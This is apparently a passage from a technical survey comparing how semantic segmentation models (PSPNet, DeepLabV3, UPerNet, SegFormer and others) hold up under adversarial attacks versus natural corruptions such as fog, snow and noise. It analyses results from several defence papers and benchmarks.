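### What stronger attacks found

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tested six PSPNets on Cityscapes at a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. One of their attacks raises the cross-entropy while pushing the backbone's features towards a random vector. They also used this attack to train two of the models. The last column uses the most harmful attack for each image.

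| Training | Clean mIoU | 6 steps of PGD | Worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only, PGD | 42.5% | 19.0% | 10.1% |
| Attacked images only, feature attack, 3 steps | 54.9% | 18.4% | 9.6% |
| Attacked images only, feature attack, 2 steps | 57.5% | 17.5% | 5.2% |
| Half clean, PGD | 69.0% | 25.8% | 0.7% |
| DDC-AT | 71.7% | 28.7% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

Among the five defended models, the rank correlation between clean and robust mIoU is 0.6 under six steps of PGD and −1 under the worst attack. An evaluator who used only the weaker six-step test would have picked DDC-AT as both accurate and robust. Halmosi and Jelasity offer the rule of thumb that a model with high clean accuracy is less likely to be truly robust. The differences among the last three models are too small to be meaningful, but the gap between them and the first three is clear.

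DDC-AT still scored 14.3% under 120 steps of PGD, but only 0.5% under the feature attack. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect gradient obfuscation, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradient does not guide PGD to them. They hypothesize that training on half clean and half attacked images causes this, and that training only on attacked images removes it.

A year later, Halmosi and colleagues extended the test to 22 defended models and ten attacks at 8/255. These included four SEA attacks, two new ones, and several that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. The SegPGD-AT models were not public, so the researchers trained their own with the published code. They also trained versions on attacked images only. These are the Cityscapes results for PSPNet.

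| Training | Clean mIoU | Robust mIoU | Clean pixel accuracy | Robust pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.3% | 0.00% | 93.1% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT | 63.9% | 0.01% | 92.8% | 0.01% |
| PGD, half clean | 61.9% | 0.04% | 92.5% | 0.03% |
| SegPGD-AT, half clean | 59.7% | 0.01% | 91.8% | 0.01% |
| PGD, attacked only | 32.7% | 16.4% | 83.8% | 51.5% |
| SegPGD-AT, attacked only | 31.2% | 20.3% | 83.3% | 69.8% |

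The clean scores are lower than in the earlier papers partly because Halmosi and colleagues did not average the predictions for an image and its mirror image. The earlier evaluations did this for clean images only, which inflated their clean scores.

None of the half-clean models kept any useful accuracy under attack. Halmosi and colleagues describe their clean performance as similar to the ordinary model's, which fits the pixel accuracies better than the mIoU, where the losses range from 2.4 to 6.6 points. On PASCAL VOC, half-clean SegPGD-AT lowered PSPNet's clean mIoU by 17 points and still left it with only 0.02% under attack, so a large loss of clean accuracy doesn't prove robustness. The retrained SegPGD-AT models apparently used three attack steps, so the seven-step version has yet to be tested against attacks this strong.

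Results for the same model also varied widely between attacks. One of the ten attacks left a DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT at 50.0% mIoU on Cityscapes, and another left it at 0.5%, though the paper's tables differ on which attack produced which score. Testing with only the first attack would have made the defence look strong.

DDC-AT does make a model harder to attack at budgets much smaller than the 8/255 it was designed for. At 0.25/255, Matyasko and colleagues measured 32.8% on Cityscapes for a PSPNet with DDC-AT and 5.6% for an undefended one. At 1/255, the defended model fell to 2.1%.

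### Background first, small objects last

Training only on attacked images left the models with some robustness but greatly reduced their clean accuracy. On Cityscapes, it halved clean mIoU. On PASCAL VOC, the resulting PSPNets and DeepLabV3s labelled 79% to 80% of clean pixels correctly, only slightly better than labelling everything as background. These models had mainly learned to recognise the background and keep labelling it correctly under attack. Among foreground pixels alone, their accuracy was 38% to 41% on clean images and 8% to 9% under attack.

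The loss need not be so severe. Croce and colleagues also trained only on attacked images, but their models stayed close to ordinary clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC. Their robustness was also uneven. Halmosi and colleagues tested two of these models, both UPerNets with ConvNeXt backbones. The smaller one scored 72.1% mIoU on clean images, against 72.5% for its undefended counterpart, and 32.8% under attack at 8/255. Averaged image by image, its mIoU fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. In an example with two photographs of birds, the attack completely erased the small birds but left much of the large one.

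The PSPNet trained with SegPGD only on attacked images had an image-wise score of 13.3% under attack, almost the same as the UPerNet's, but its usual mIoU was only 5.9%. By the usual mIoU, the UPerNet therefore looks more than five times as robust. The UPerNet is still the far better model because its clean scores are two to three times as high. It was also attacked with twice the budget used in its training, so the bias against small objects could be milder at 4/255.

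### Starting from a robust classifier

Croce and colleagues trained these UPerNets with PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training). Segmentation models usually start with a backbone trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. PIR-AT instead starts with a classifier that has already had adversarial training. Croce and colleagues add a randomly initialised decoder and train the whole model on attacked images, with a budget of 4/255 and usually five steps of PGD.

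They used ordinary cross-entropy to compute the training perturbations. As they had expected, their new attack losses did not improve training. The Jensen-Shannon loss, for example, gives little weight to badly misclassified pixels, which most need correcting in training.

They trained the same UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone in six ways on PASCAL VOC to separate the effect of the starting point from that of longer training. The cost column gives the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, multiplied by k + 1. It excludes training the ImageNet classifier, which others had already published. The scores under attack come from SEA.

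| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean mIoU | mIoU at 4/255 | mIoU at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

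Clean mIoU varies by 4.3 points, while mIoU at 4/255 ranges from almost zero to 65%. The rank correlation between clean mIoU and mIoU at 8/255 is −0.77. With the architecture held fixed, clean mIoU alone could not have predicted these results.

The model in the first row was trained only on attacked images for 50 epochs, yet it has no robustness, and its clean mIoU is slightly above the 77.2% of the undefended UPerNet. Training only on attacked images is therefore not enough if the attack is too weak or the training too short. Starting from a robust classifier produced a robust model with the same amount of training, and that model was more robust than one trained for six times as many epochs from the ordinary initialization.

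Zhang and colleagues' formula, applied loosely to pixel accuracy, shows that adversarial training can greatly reduce boundary error with little loss of clean accuracy. In the first row, the clean error is 6.6% and the boundary error at 8/255 is 93.4%, since the attack flips every correct pixel. For the robust start with five steps, the clean error rises to 7.3% and the boundary error falls to 21.0%.

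These figures are from the original paper. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reprints results for this UPerNet, but appears to have swapped two columns in one row, where the mIoU under attack (79.5%) is higher than the clean score.

### ConvNeXt and a Vision Transformer after the same defence

On ADE20K, Croce and colleagues applied PIR-AT to the convolutional UPerNet and to Segmenter, a transformer with a ViT-S (small Vision Transformer) backbone. They trained both models for 128 epochs with five attack steps.

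| Model and starting classifier | Clean mIoU | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, ordinary | 26.1% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Segmenter, ViT-S, ordinary | 26.8% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt-T, robust | 31.7% | 17.2% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Segmenter, ViT-S, robust | 28.7% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

With the robust start, the CNN leads by 2.3 points at 4/255 and the transformer leads by 0.4 points at 8/255. Their retention ratios at 4/255 are also close, at 0.54 for the CNN and 0.52 for the transformer. Under TsallisPGD, which Matyasko and colleagues ran on the same pair, the CNN again leads at 4/255 and the transformer at 8/255. The wide gaps between undefended CNNs and transformers in the transfer and query attacks don't appear here.

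The two models aren't perfectly matched. UPerNet has 60 million parameters and Segmenter has 26 million, and their decoders and training settings differ. The ConvNeXt classifier was also more robust from the start, with 49.5% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 44.4% for the ViT. These differences probably favour the CNN, so the comparison can't rule out a modest advantage for transformers of equal size.

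Two CNNs can differ much more. On PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet with ResNet-50 trained with PIR-AT reached 68.9% mIoU on clean images and 11.2% under attack at 8/255, compared with 75.2% and 34.6% for the UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T. The robust ResNet-50 classifier had only 35% accuracy under attack on ImageNet. After adversarial training, the age and quality of the backbone thus seem to matter more than whether it uses convolution or attention, although the two comparisons come from different datasets.

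Croce and colleagues also checked whether the defended Segmenter's gradients might be masked, as DDC-AT's seem to be. If they were, perturbations computed on another model might be more effective than those computed on the Segmenter itself. At 8/255, perturbations from an undefended Segmenter left it with 28.0% and those from a less robust defended one with 23.8%. SEA, which uses the attacked model's own gradients, reduced it to about 5%, so those gradients were more useful to an attacker than another model's.

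### Newer defences on Cityscapes

PIR-AT's published models cover PASCAL VOC and ADE20K but not street scenes. When Matyasko and colleagues selected the strongest robust model for each dataset in 2026, they still chose the PSPNet with DDC-AT for Cityscapes.

In January 2026, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, presented EroSeg-AT. Its attack starts with correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below 0.8, because these are easy to flip, and then spreads to more confident ones. The confidence limit at step t is

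τ_t = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

It reaches 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three. This is the reverse of TsallisPGD, which starts with the pixels hardest to flip. The idea is that a segmentation model uses neighbouring pixels to correct isolated errors, so the attack should first weaken the pixels around a stable one.

| Model on Cityscapes | Training | Clean mIoU | 10 steps of PGD | 20 steps of PGD |
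|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | Ordinary | 60.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepLabV3 | EroSeg-AT, 3 steps | 53.4% | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| DeepLabV3 | EroSeg-AT, 7 steps | 50.9% | 33.1% | 25.4% |
| PSPNet | Ordinary | 59.2% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| PSPNet | EroSeg-AT, 3 steps | 52.7% | 27.9% | 16.4% |
| PSPNet | EroSeg-AT, 7 steps | 51.6% | 31.6% | 21.4% |

There are good reasons to doubt that this robustness would survive a stronger test. The defended models lost another 8 to 11 points between 10 and 20 steps, so their scores were still falling fast when the attack stopped. The paper also sets α, the usual symbol for the step size, to 0.001. If the test attacks used this value, 20 steps could shift a colour value by only about 5/255 from its starting point, less than the stated 8/255. The training loss combines clean and attacked images, much like the earlier defences that failed. The only other test used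 the Carlini-Wagner attack, which did less damage than PGD.

One set of results helps explain why researchers can reach opposite conclusions about clean and robust accuracy. Song and colleagues trained DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes with five attacks, each with three and with seven steps. The rank correlation between clean mIoU and mIoU after 20 steps of PGD is 1 among the five three-step models, 0.9 among the five seven-step models, and −0.42 across all ten. More attack steps in training lower clean mIoU and raise resistance to PGD, while a better attack at the same number of steps improves both. Comparing models trained with the same number of steps would therefore suggest that accuracy and robustness rise together, while comparing models trained with different numbers of steps would suggest a trade-off.

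*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* tested a defence that doesn't use adversarial training. It trained DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer on Cityscapes images partly repainted in other styles, and both lost a smaller share of their accuracy under attack than models trained on the original images. This suggests that the method may help both CNNs and transformers, but the only attack was single-step FGSM, so the result doesn't show that either would resist stronger attacks.

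### When a small loss is good news

The size of the drop in clean accuracy doesn't show whether a defence works. DDC-AT lowered a PSPNet's clean accuracy by 2.4 points on Cityscapes and gave it no protection at 8/255, while PIR-AT lowered the UPerNet's by 2.0 points on PASCAL VOC and left it with 34.6% under attack. Weak training is the easier and more common way to keep clean accuracy high, so a small drop is a reason to test the defence more rigorously. PIR-AT has passed such tests by two other groups, at least when measured by the usual mIoU.

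The small drop in clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC also understates the effect of adversarial training, because the backbone had already lost some accuracy before it was trained for segmentation. The robust ConvNeXt-T classifier scores 72.7% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary one. Segmentation accuracy also drops clearly on ADE20K, which has many more classes than PASCAL VOC, from 41.1% for the undefended UPerNet to 31.7% for the defended one.

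Whether a defence is worth its price depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose it costs c points of clean mIoU and adds r points under attack. Averaged over all images, it then breaks even when the share of attacked images is roughly

p = c / (c + r)

The table assumes that the undefended model scores zero under attack.

| Defence and dataset | Budget | Clean loss c | Gain r | Break-even share p |
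|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, PIR-AT, PASCAL VOC | 8/255 | 2.0 | 34.6 | 5% |
| UPerNet, PIR-AT, ADE20K | 4/255 | 9.4 | 17.2 | 35% |
| DeepLabV3, SegPGD on attacked images only, Cityscapes | 8/255 | 33.6 | 20.7 | 62% |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT, Cityscapes | 8/255 | 2.4 | 0.01 | over 99% |

The DeepLabV3 in the third row has the highest robust mIoU that Halmosi and colleagues measured on Cityscapes with PSPNet or DeepLabV3. It would do better on average than an undefended model only if attackers altered more than six in ten images. That average gives errors caused by an attack the same weight as any other errors. A carmaker that fears one well-timed attack might accept a larger loss of clean accuracy, but it would need to know whether the defended model still detects distant pedestrians.

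## Weather, noise and blur compared with attacks

Researchers often describe accurate segmentation models, especially transformers, as "more robust". Most of the experiments behind this claim used natural corruptions, which are changes such as fog, noise or blur that no attacker designed. Corruptions are much easier to test than attacks because the same altered images work for every model and testing requires no gradients. Kamann and Rother set attacks aside for a different reason, calling them "typically not realistic".

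### Accuracy and corruption in CNNs

Kamann and Rother trained DeepLabV3+ with six convolutional backbones on clean Cityscapes images. They tested these models and six other CNNs on 19 corruptions. The averages below come from their results for 18 of the corruptions, excluding the mild lens blur, which hardly affected most models. For noise, they counted only the three weakest of five severity levels.

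| Model | Clean mIoU | Average under corruption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0% | 33.4% | 46% |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 38.3% | 50% |
| DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1% | 41.1% | 53% |
| DeepLabV3+, Xception-41 | 77.8% | 44.3% | 57% |
| DeepLabV3+, Xception-65 | 78.4% | 44.6% | 57% |
| DeepLabV3+, Xception-71 | 78.6% | 45.1% | 57% |
| ICNet | 65.9% | 28.6% | 43% |
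| FCN, VGG-16 | 66.7% | 27.5% | 41% |
| DilatedNet | 68.6% | 31.0% | 45% |
| ResNet-38 | 77.5% | 36.8% | 47% |
| PSPNet | 78.8% | 34.9% | 44% |
| GSCNN | 80.9% | 39.6% | 49% |

Within DeepLabV3+, the more accurate models also keep a larger share of their clean mIoU under corruption, with a rank correlation of 0.94 before rounding. Their higher scores on corrupted images are therefore not due only to their higher clean mIoU. The claim that more accurate models are more robust to corruption is well supported for this family.

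Across all 12 models, the correlation drops to 0.56. PSPNet and the Xception-71 model differ by 0.2 points on clean images but by 10 points under corruption.

Changing a component of DeepLabV3+ other than the backbone can also move clean accuracy and robustness to noise in opposite directions. One variant of the Xception-71 model uses a Dense Prediction Cell, a module that an automated search designed for high accuracy on clean images. The module raised clean mIoU from 78.6% to 78.8% but cut mIoU under Gaussian noise from 14.9% to 7.3%. Removing the model's parallel dilated filters lowered clean mIoU to 73.9% but raised mIoU under noise to 18.5%. Kamann and Rother suspect that the automated search overfitted to clean images.

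### Transformers in edited street scenes

In *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) used an image-editing model to change the weather, season or lighting in Cityscapes validation images. People then removed edited images that no longer matched their original labels, leaving 93% to 100% of the images for each of the eight conditions.

| Model | Backbone | Clean mIoU | Average of eight conditions | Loss in points | Snow only |
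|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | CNN | 76.3% | 61.0% | 15.2 | 27.0% |
| DeepLabV3+ | CNN | 79.6% | 51.2% | 28.4 | 22.3% |
| DDRNet | CNN | 80.0% | 59.3% | 20.6 | 30.2% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Transformer | 76.5% | 61.2% | 16.0 | 46.9% |
| SETR | Transformer | 77.6% | 68.0% | 9.8 | 61.4% |
| Mask2Former | Transformer | 82.6% | 68.2% | 14.3 | 62.8% |

The CNNs lost 21.4 mIoU points on average and the transformers lost 12.8. Clean mIoU would not have predicted this difference, since DeepLabV3+ scored three points above SegFormer on clean images but ten points below it on corrupted ones. The rank correlation between clean mIoU and the eight-condition average is only 0.14.

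The CNNs' and transformers' scores overlap, however. ICNet and SegFormer-B0 have nearly the same clean score and nearly the same average across the edited scenes, although SegFormer-B0 does far better in snow. Much of the transformers' average advantage comes from SETR and Mask2Former. SETR uses a large Vision Transformer and needs 24 GB of memory, while none of the CNNs needs more than 7.5 GB, so model size could explain part of its lead.

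The editing may also cause some of the drop in accuracy. Changing a scene to "sunny" lowered the six models' accuracy by 23 points on average, nearly twice as much as changing it to rain, even though the models were trained on daytime scenes in mostly good weather. The edited sunny images may therefore contain artefacts that real sunshine would not produce.

### Real bad weather

Real photographs avoid editing artefacts. De Jorge tested Cityscapes models on IDD, which shows streets in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and on ACDC, which shows European-style street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The advantage of recent models over older ResNets grew as the images differed more from the training data. From Cityscapes to ACDC, the mIoU error (100% minus mIoU) roughly doubled for the recent models and tripled for the ResNets.

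SETR and Segmenter were among the best models on ACDC, although neither was significantly better than the ResNets on Cityscapes. Clean mIoU therefore didn't predict their strength in bad weather. The advantage isn't specific to transformers, since the recent models included ConvNeXt, which is a CNN.

A smaller comparison on ACDC shows how training affects the result. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures, some of which come from earlier work. HRNet is a CNN.

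| Model and training | Cityscapes mIoU | ACDC mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| HRNet, ordinary | 70.5% | 41.5% |
| HRNet, CutMix | 72.7% | 40.7% |
| HRNet, added blur, fog and noise | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| SegFormer, ordinary | 67.9% | 47.0% |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another. It made HRNet more accurate in good weather and slightly less accurate in bad weather, while training with blur, fog and noise did the reverse. SegFormer had the lowest clean score and the highest score in bad weather.

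### Changes in colour, material, size and position

In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues tested 13 models on edited images from PASCAL VOC and COCO-Stuff, which has more classes. Some edits changed the colour or material of objects, shrank them or moved them. Others changed the weather or style of the whole image. To check for editing artefacts, they passed the images through the same kind of editing model without requesting a change, which lowered average mIoU by only about one point.

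More accurate models were more robust to the changes in appearance. On PASCAL VOC, the four CNNs kept 81% to 86% of their mIoU under these changes, the four transformers kept 87% to 91%, and the five open-vocabulary models, which can segment classes named in text, kept 90% to 94%. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between mIoU before the changes and the share kept is about 0.95 on PASCAL VOC and 0.83 on COCO-Stuff.

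The pattern disappears when objects shrink or move, even though these changes aren't attacks either. The same correlation is about 0.1 on PASCAL VOC and −0.4 on COCO-Stuff, and transformers no longer have a clear advantage. All the models kept between 89% and 99% of their mIoU, so their ranking depends on small differences.

Yin and colleagues suggest self-attention, larger pretraining datasets and larger models as possible reasons for the transformers' advantage under appearance changes. Their comparison can't separate these factors, because three of the four CNNs use ResNet-50 and none uses ConvNeXt.

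### Corruptions in SemSegBench

The segmentation benchmark in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes both corruptions and attacks, which allows a direct test of whether robustness to one correlates with robustness to the other. Its corruption score is a model's lowest mIoU across 15 synthetic corruptions at the middle of five severity levels. On ADE20K, this score correlated somewhat with clean mIoU. DeepLabV3 scored poorly, while InternImage scored comparatively well but still lost a lot of accuracy.

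Transformer backbones also had a significant advantage in the benchmark, but it didn't count InternImage, which is convolutional, as a CNN. Doing so would probably narrow the gap. In object detection, transformers were also more robust to corruption than most CNNs, though the larger ConvNeXt backbone was about as robust. As in de Jorge's results, modern CNNs seem to have much of the same robustness as transformers.

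These synthetic corruptions appear to be a reasonable stand-in for real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found that models trained on Cityscapes ranked similarly by their average score over the synthetic corruptions and by their mIoU on ACDC. The correlation was also high when each model was scored on its worst corruption. Individual corruptions were less reliable, and scores on synthetic fog correlated only weakly with ACDC scores.

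Resistance to corruptions was a much poorer predictor of resistance to attacks. The two were positively but not strongly correlated under ℓ2 attacks, and uncorrelated under ℓ∞ attacks, which reduced almost every model's score to near zero.

Even the weak ℓ2 correlation may come mostly from clean accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that clean mIoU has a correlation of 0.8 with robustness to ℓ2 attacks and 0.6 with robustness to corruptions. The two kinds of robustness would then have a correlation of about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, even if they were uncorrelated among models with equal clean mIoU. A moderate correlation therefore doesn't show that the same property protects a model from both corruptions and attacks.

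### Why the two kinds of robustness differ

A corruption does not depend on the model, while an attack is chosen to harm a particular model as much as possible. For small changes, we can estimate the effect of this difference from the gradient h of the model's loss with respect to the image, because a change δ raises the loss by about Σᵢ hᵢδᵢ.

One model can be more robust than another to brightening but less robust to attack. Suppose an image has only two colour values, and the loss gradient with respect to them is (3, −3) for model A and (1, 1) for model B. Brightening both values by one unit leaves A's loss unchanged, because the two effects cancel, and raises B's loss by 2. An attacker who may change each value by one unit in either direction can raise A's loss by 6 and B's by 2.

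With many colour values, random noise mostly cancels itself out in the same way. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical size of the change in the loss is

ε · ‖h‖₂ = ε · √(Σᵢ hᵢ²)

An attacker who chooses every direction raises the loss by

ε · ‖h‖₁ = ε · Σᵢ |hᵢ|

A full Cityscapes frame has about 6.3 million colour values. If the entries of h follow a bell curve, the attack changes the loss about 2,000 times as much as random noise of the same strength. The ratio is smaller when the gradient is concentrated in fewer colour values, but it is still large unless that number is very small.

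Noise must therefore be much stronger than an attack to do similar damage. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* uses nonzero noise limits from 0.03 to 0.9, apparently for pixel values between 0 and 1. The usual attack budget of 8/255 is about as large as the smallest of these limits. At the higher noise levels, the gradient at the clean image does little to predict the result, which depends more on whether the model's features still work on images so unlike its training data.

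Testing a model on the worst of 15 corruptions is still not equivalent to attacking it, because all 15 were chosen without looking at the model. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can set most colour values to any of 17 whole-number levels, independently of the others.

Quality checks in corruption benchmarks can widen the difference between corruptions and attacks. Yin and colleagues excluded pixels where a reference model's loss was more than twice the usual loss for the class, because such pixels often indicated a faulty edit. This makes sense for testing ordinary changes in appearance, but an attacker tries to produce these high losses.

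### Where the results carry over

SegFormer's accuracy can fall much further under attack than in bad weather. It averaged 61.2% mIoU in the edited Cityscapes scenes and 46.9% in snow, its worst condition. In the transfer experiments described earlier, a SegFormer with the same clean mIoU fell to 1.9% when the attacker used that model's own gradients. When the disturbance affected only part of the image, SegFormer was more robust than most CNNs under noise but less robust under attack.

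Corruption tests may be more informative about attackers who can't compute the model's gradients. Three designs were tested both on the edited street scenes and against the query attack that used only predicted labels. On the edited scenes, SETR had the highest mIoU, followed by SegFormer and then DeepLabV3+. The order was the same under the query attack, whose scattered pixels resemble noise, though that test used DeepLabV3 instead of DeepLabV3+. Three models are also too few to establish a rule.

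Some training methods improve both kinds of robustness. In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, training on images with altered styles made DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer more robust to both corruptions and a weak attack. The altered styles are meant to make models rely less on texture and more on shape. Kamann and Rother cite work by Ford and colleagues, who found that training against attacks improved resistance to many corruptions.

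A model's true worst-case mIoU within a budget is a lower limit on its mIoU under every corruption that stays within that budget. Good results under any number of corruptions don't guarantee good results under attack. This is a reason to expect attack robustness to carry over to corruptions more readily than the reverse. However, the limit doesn't apply to dense fog or snow, which change many colour values by far more than 8/255.
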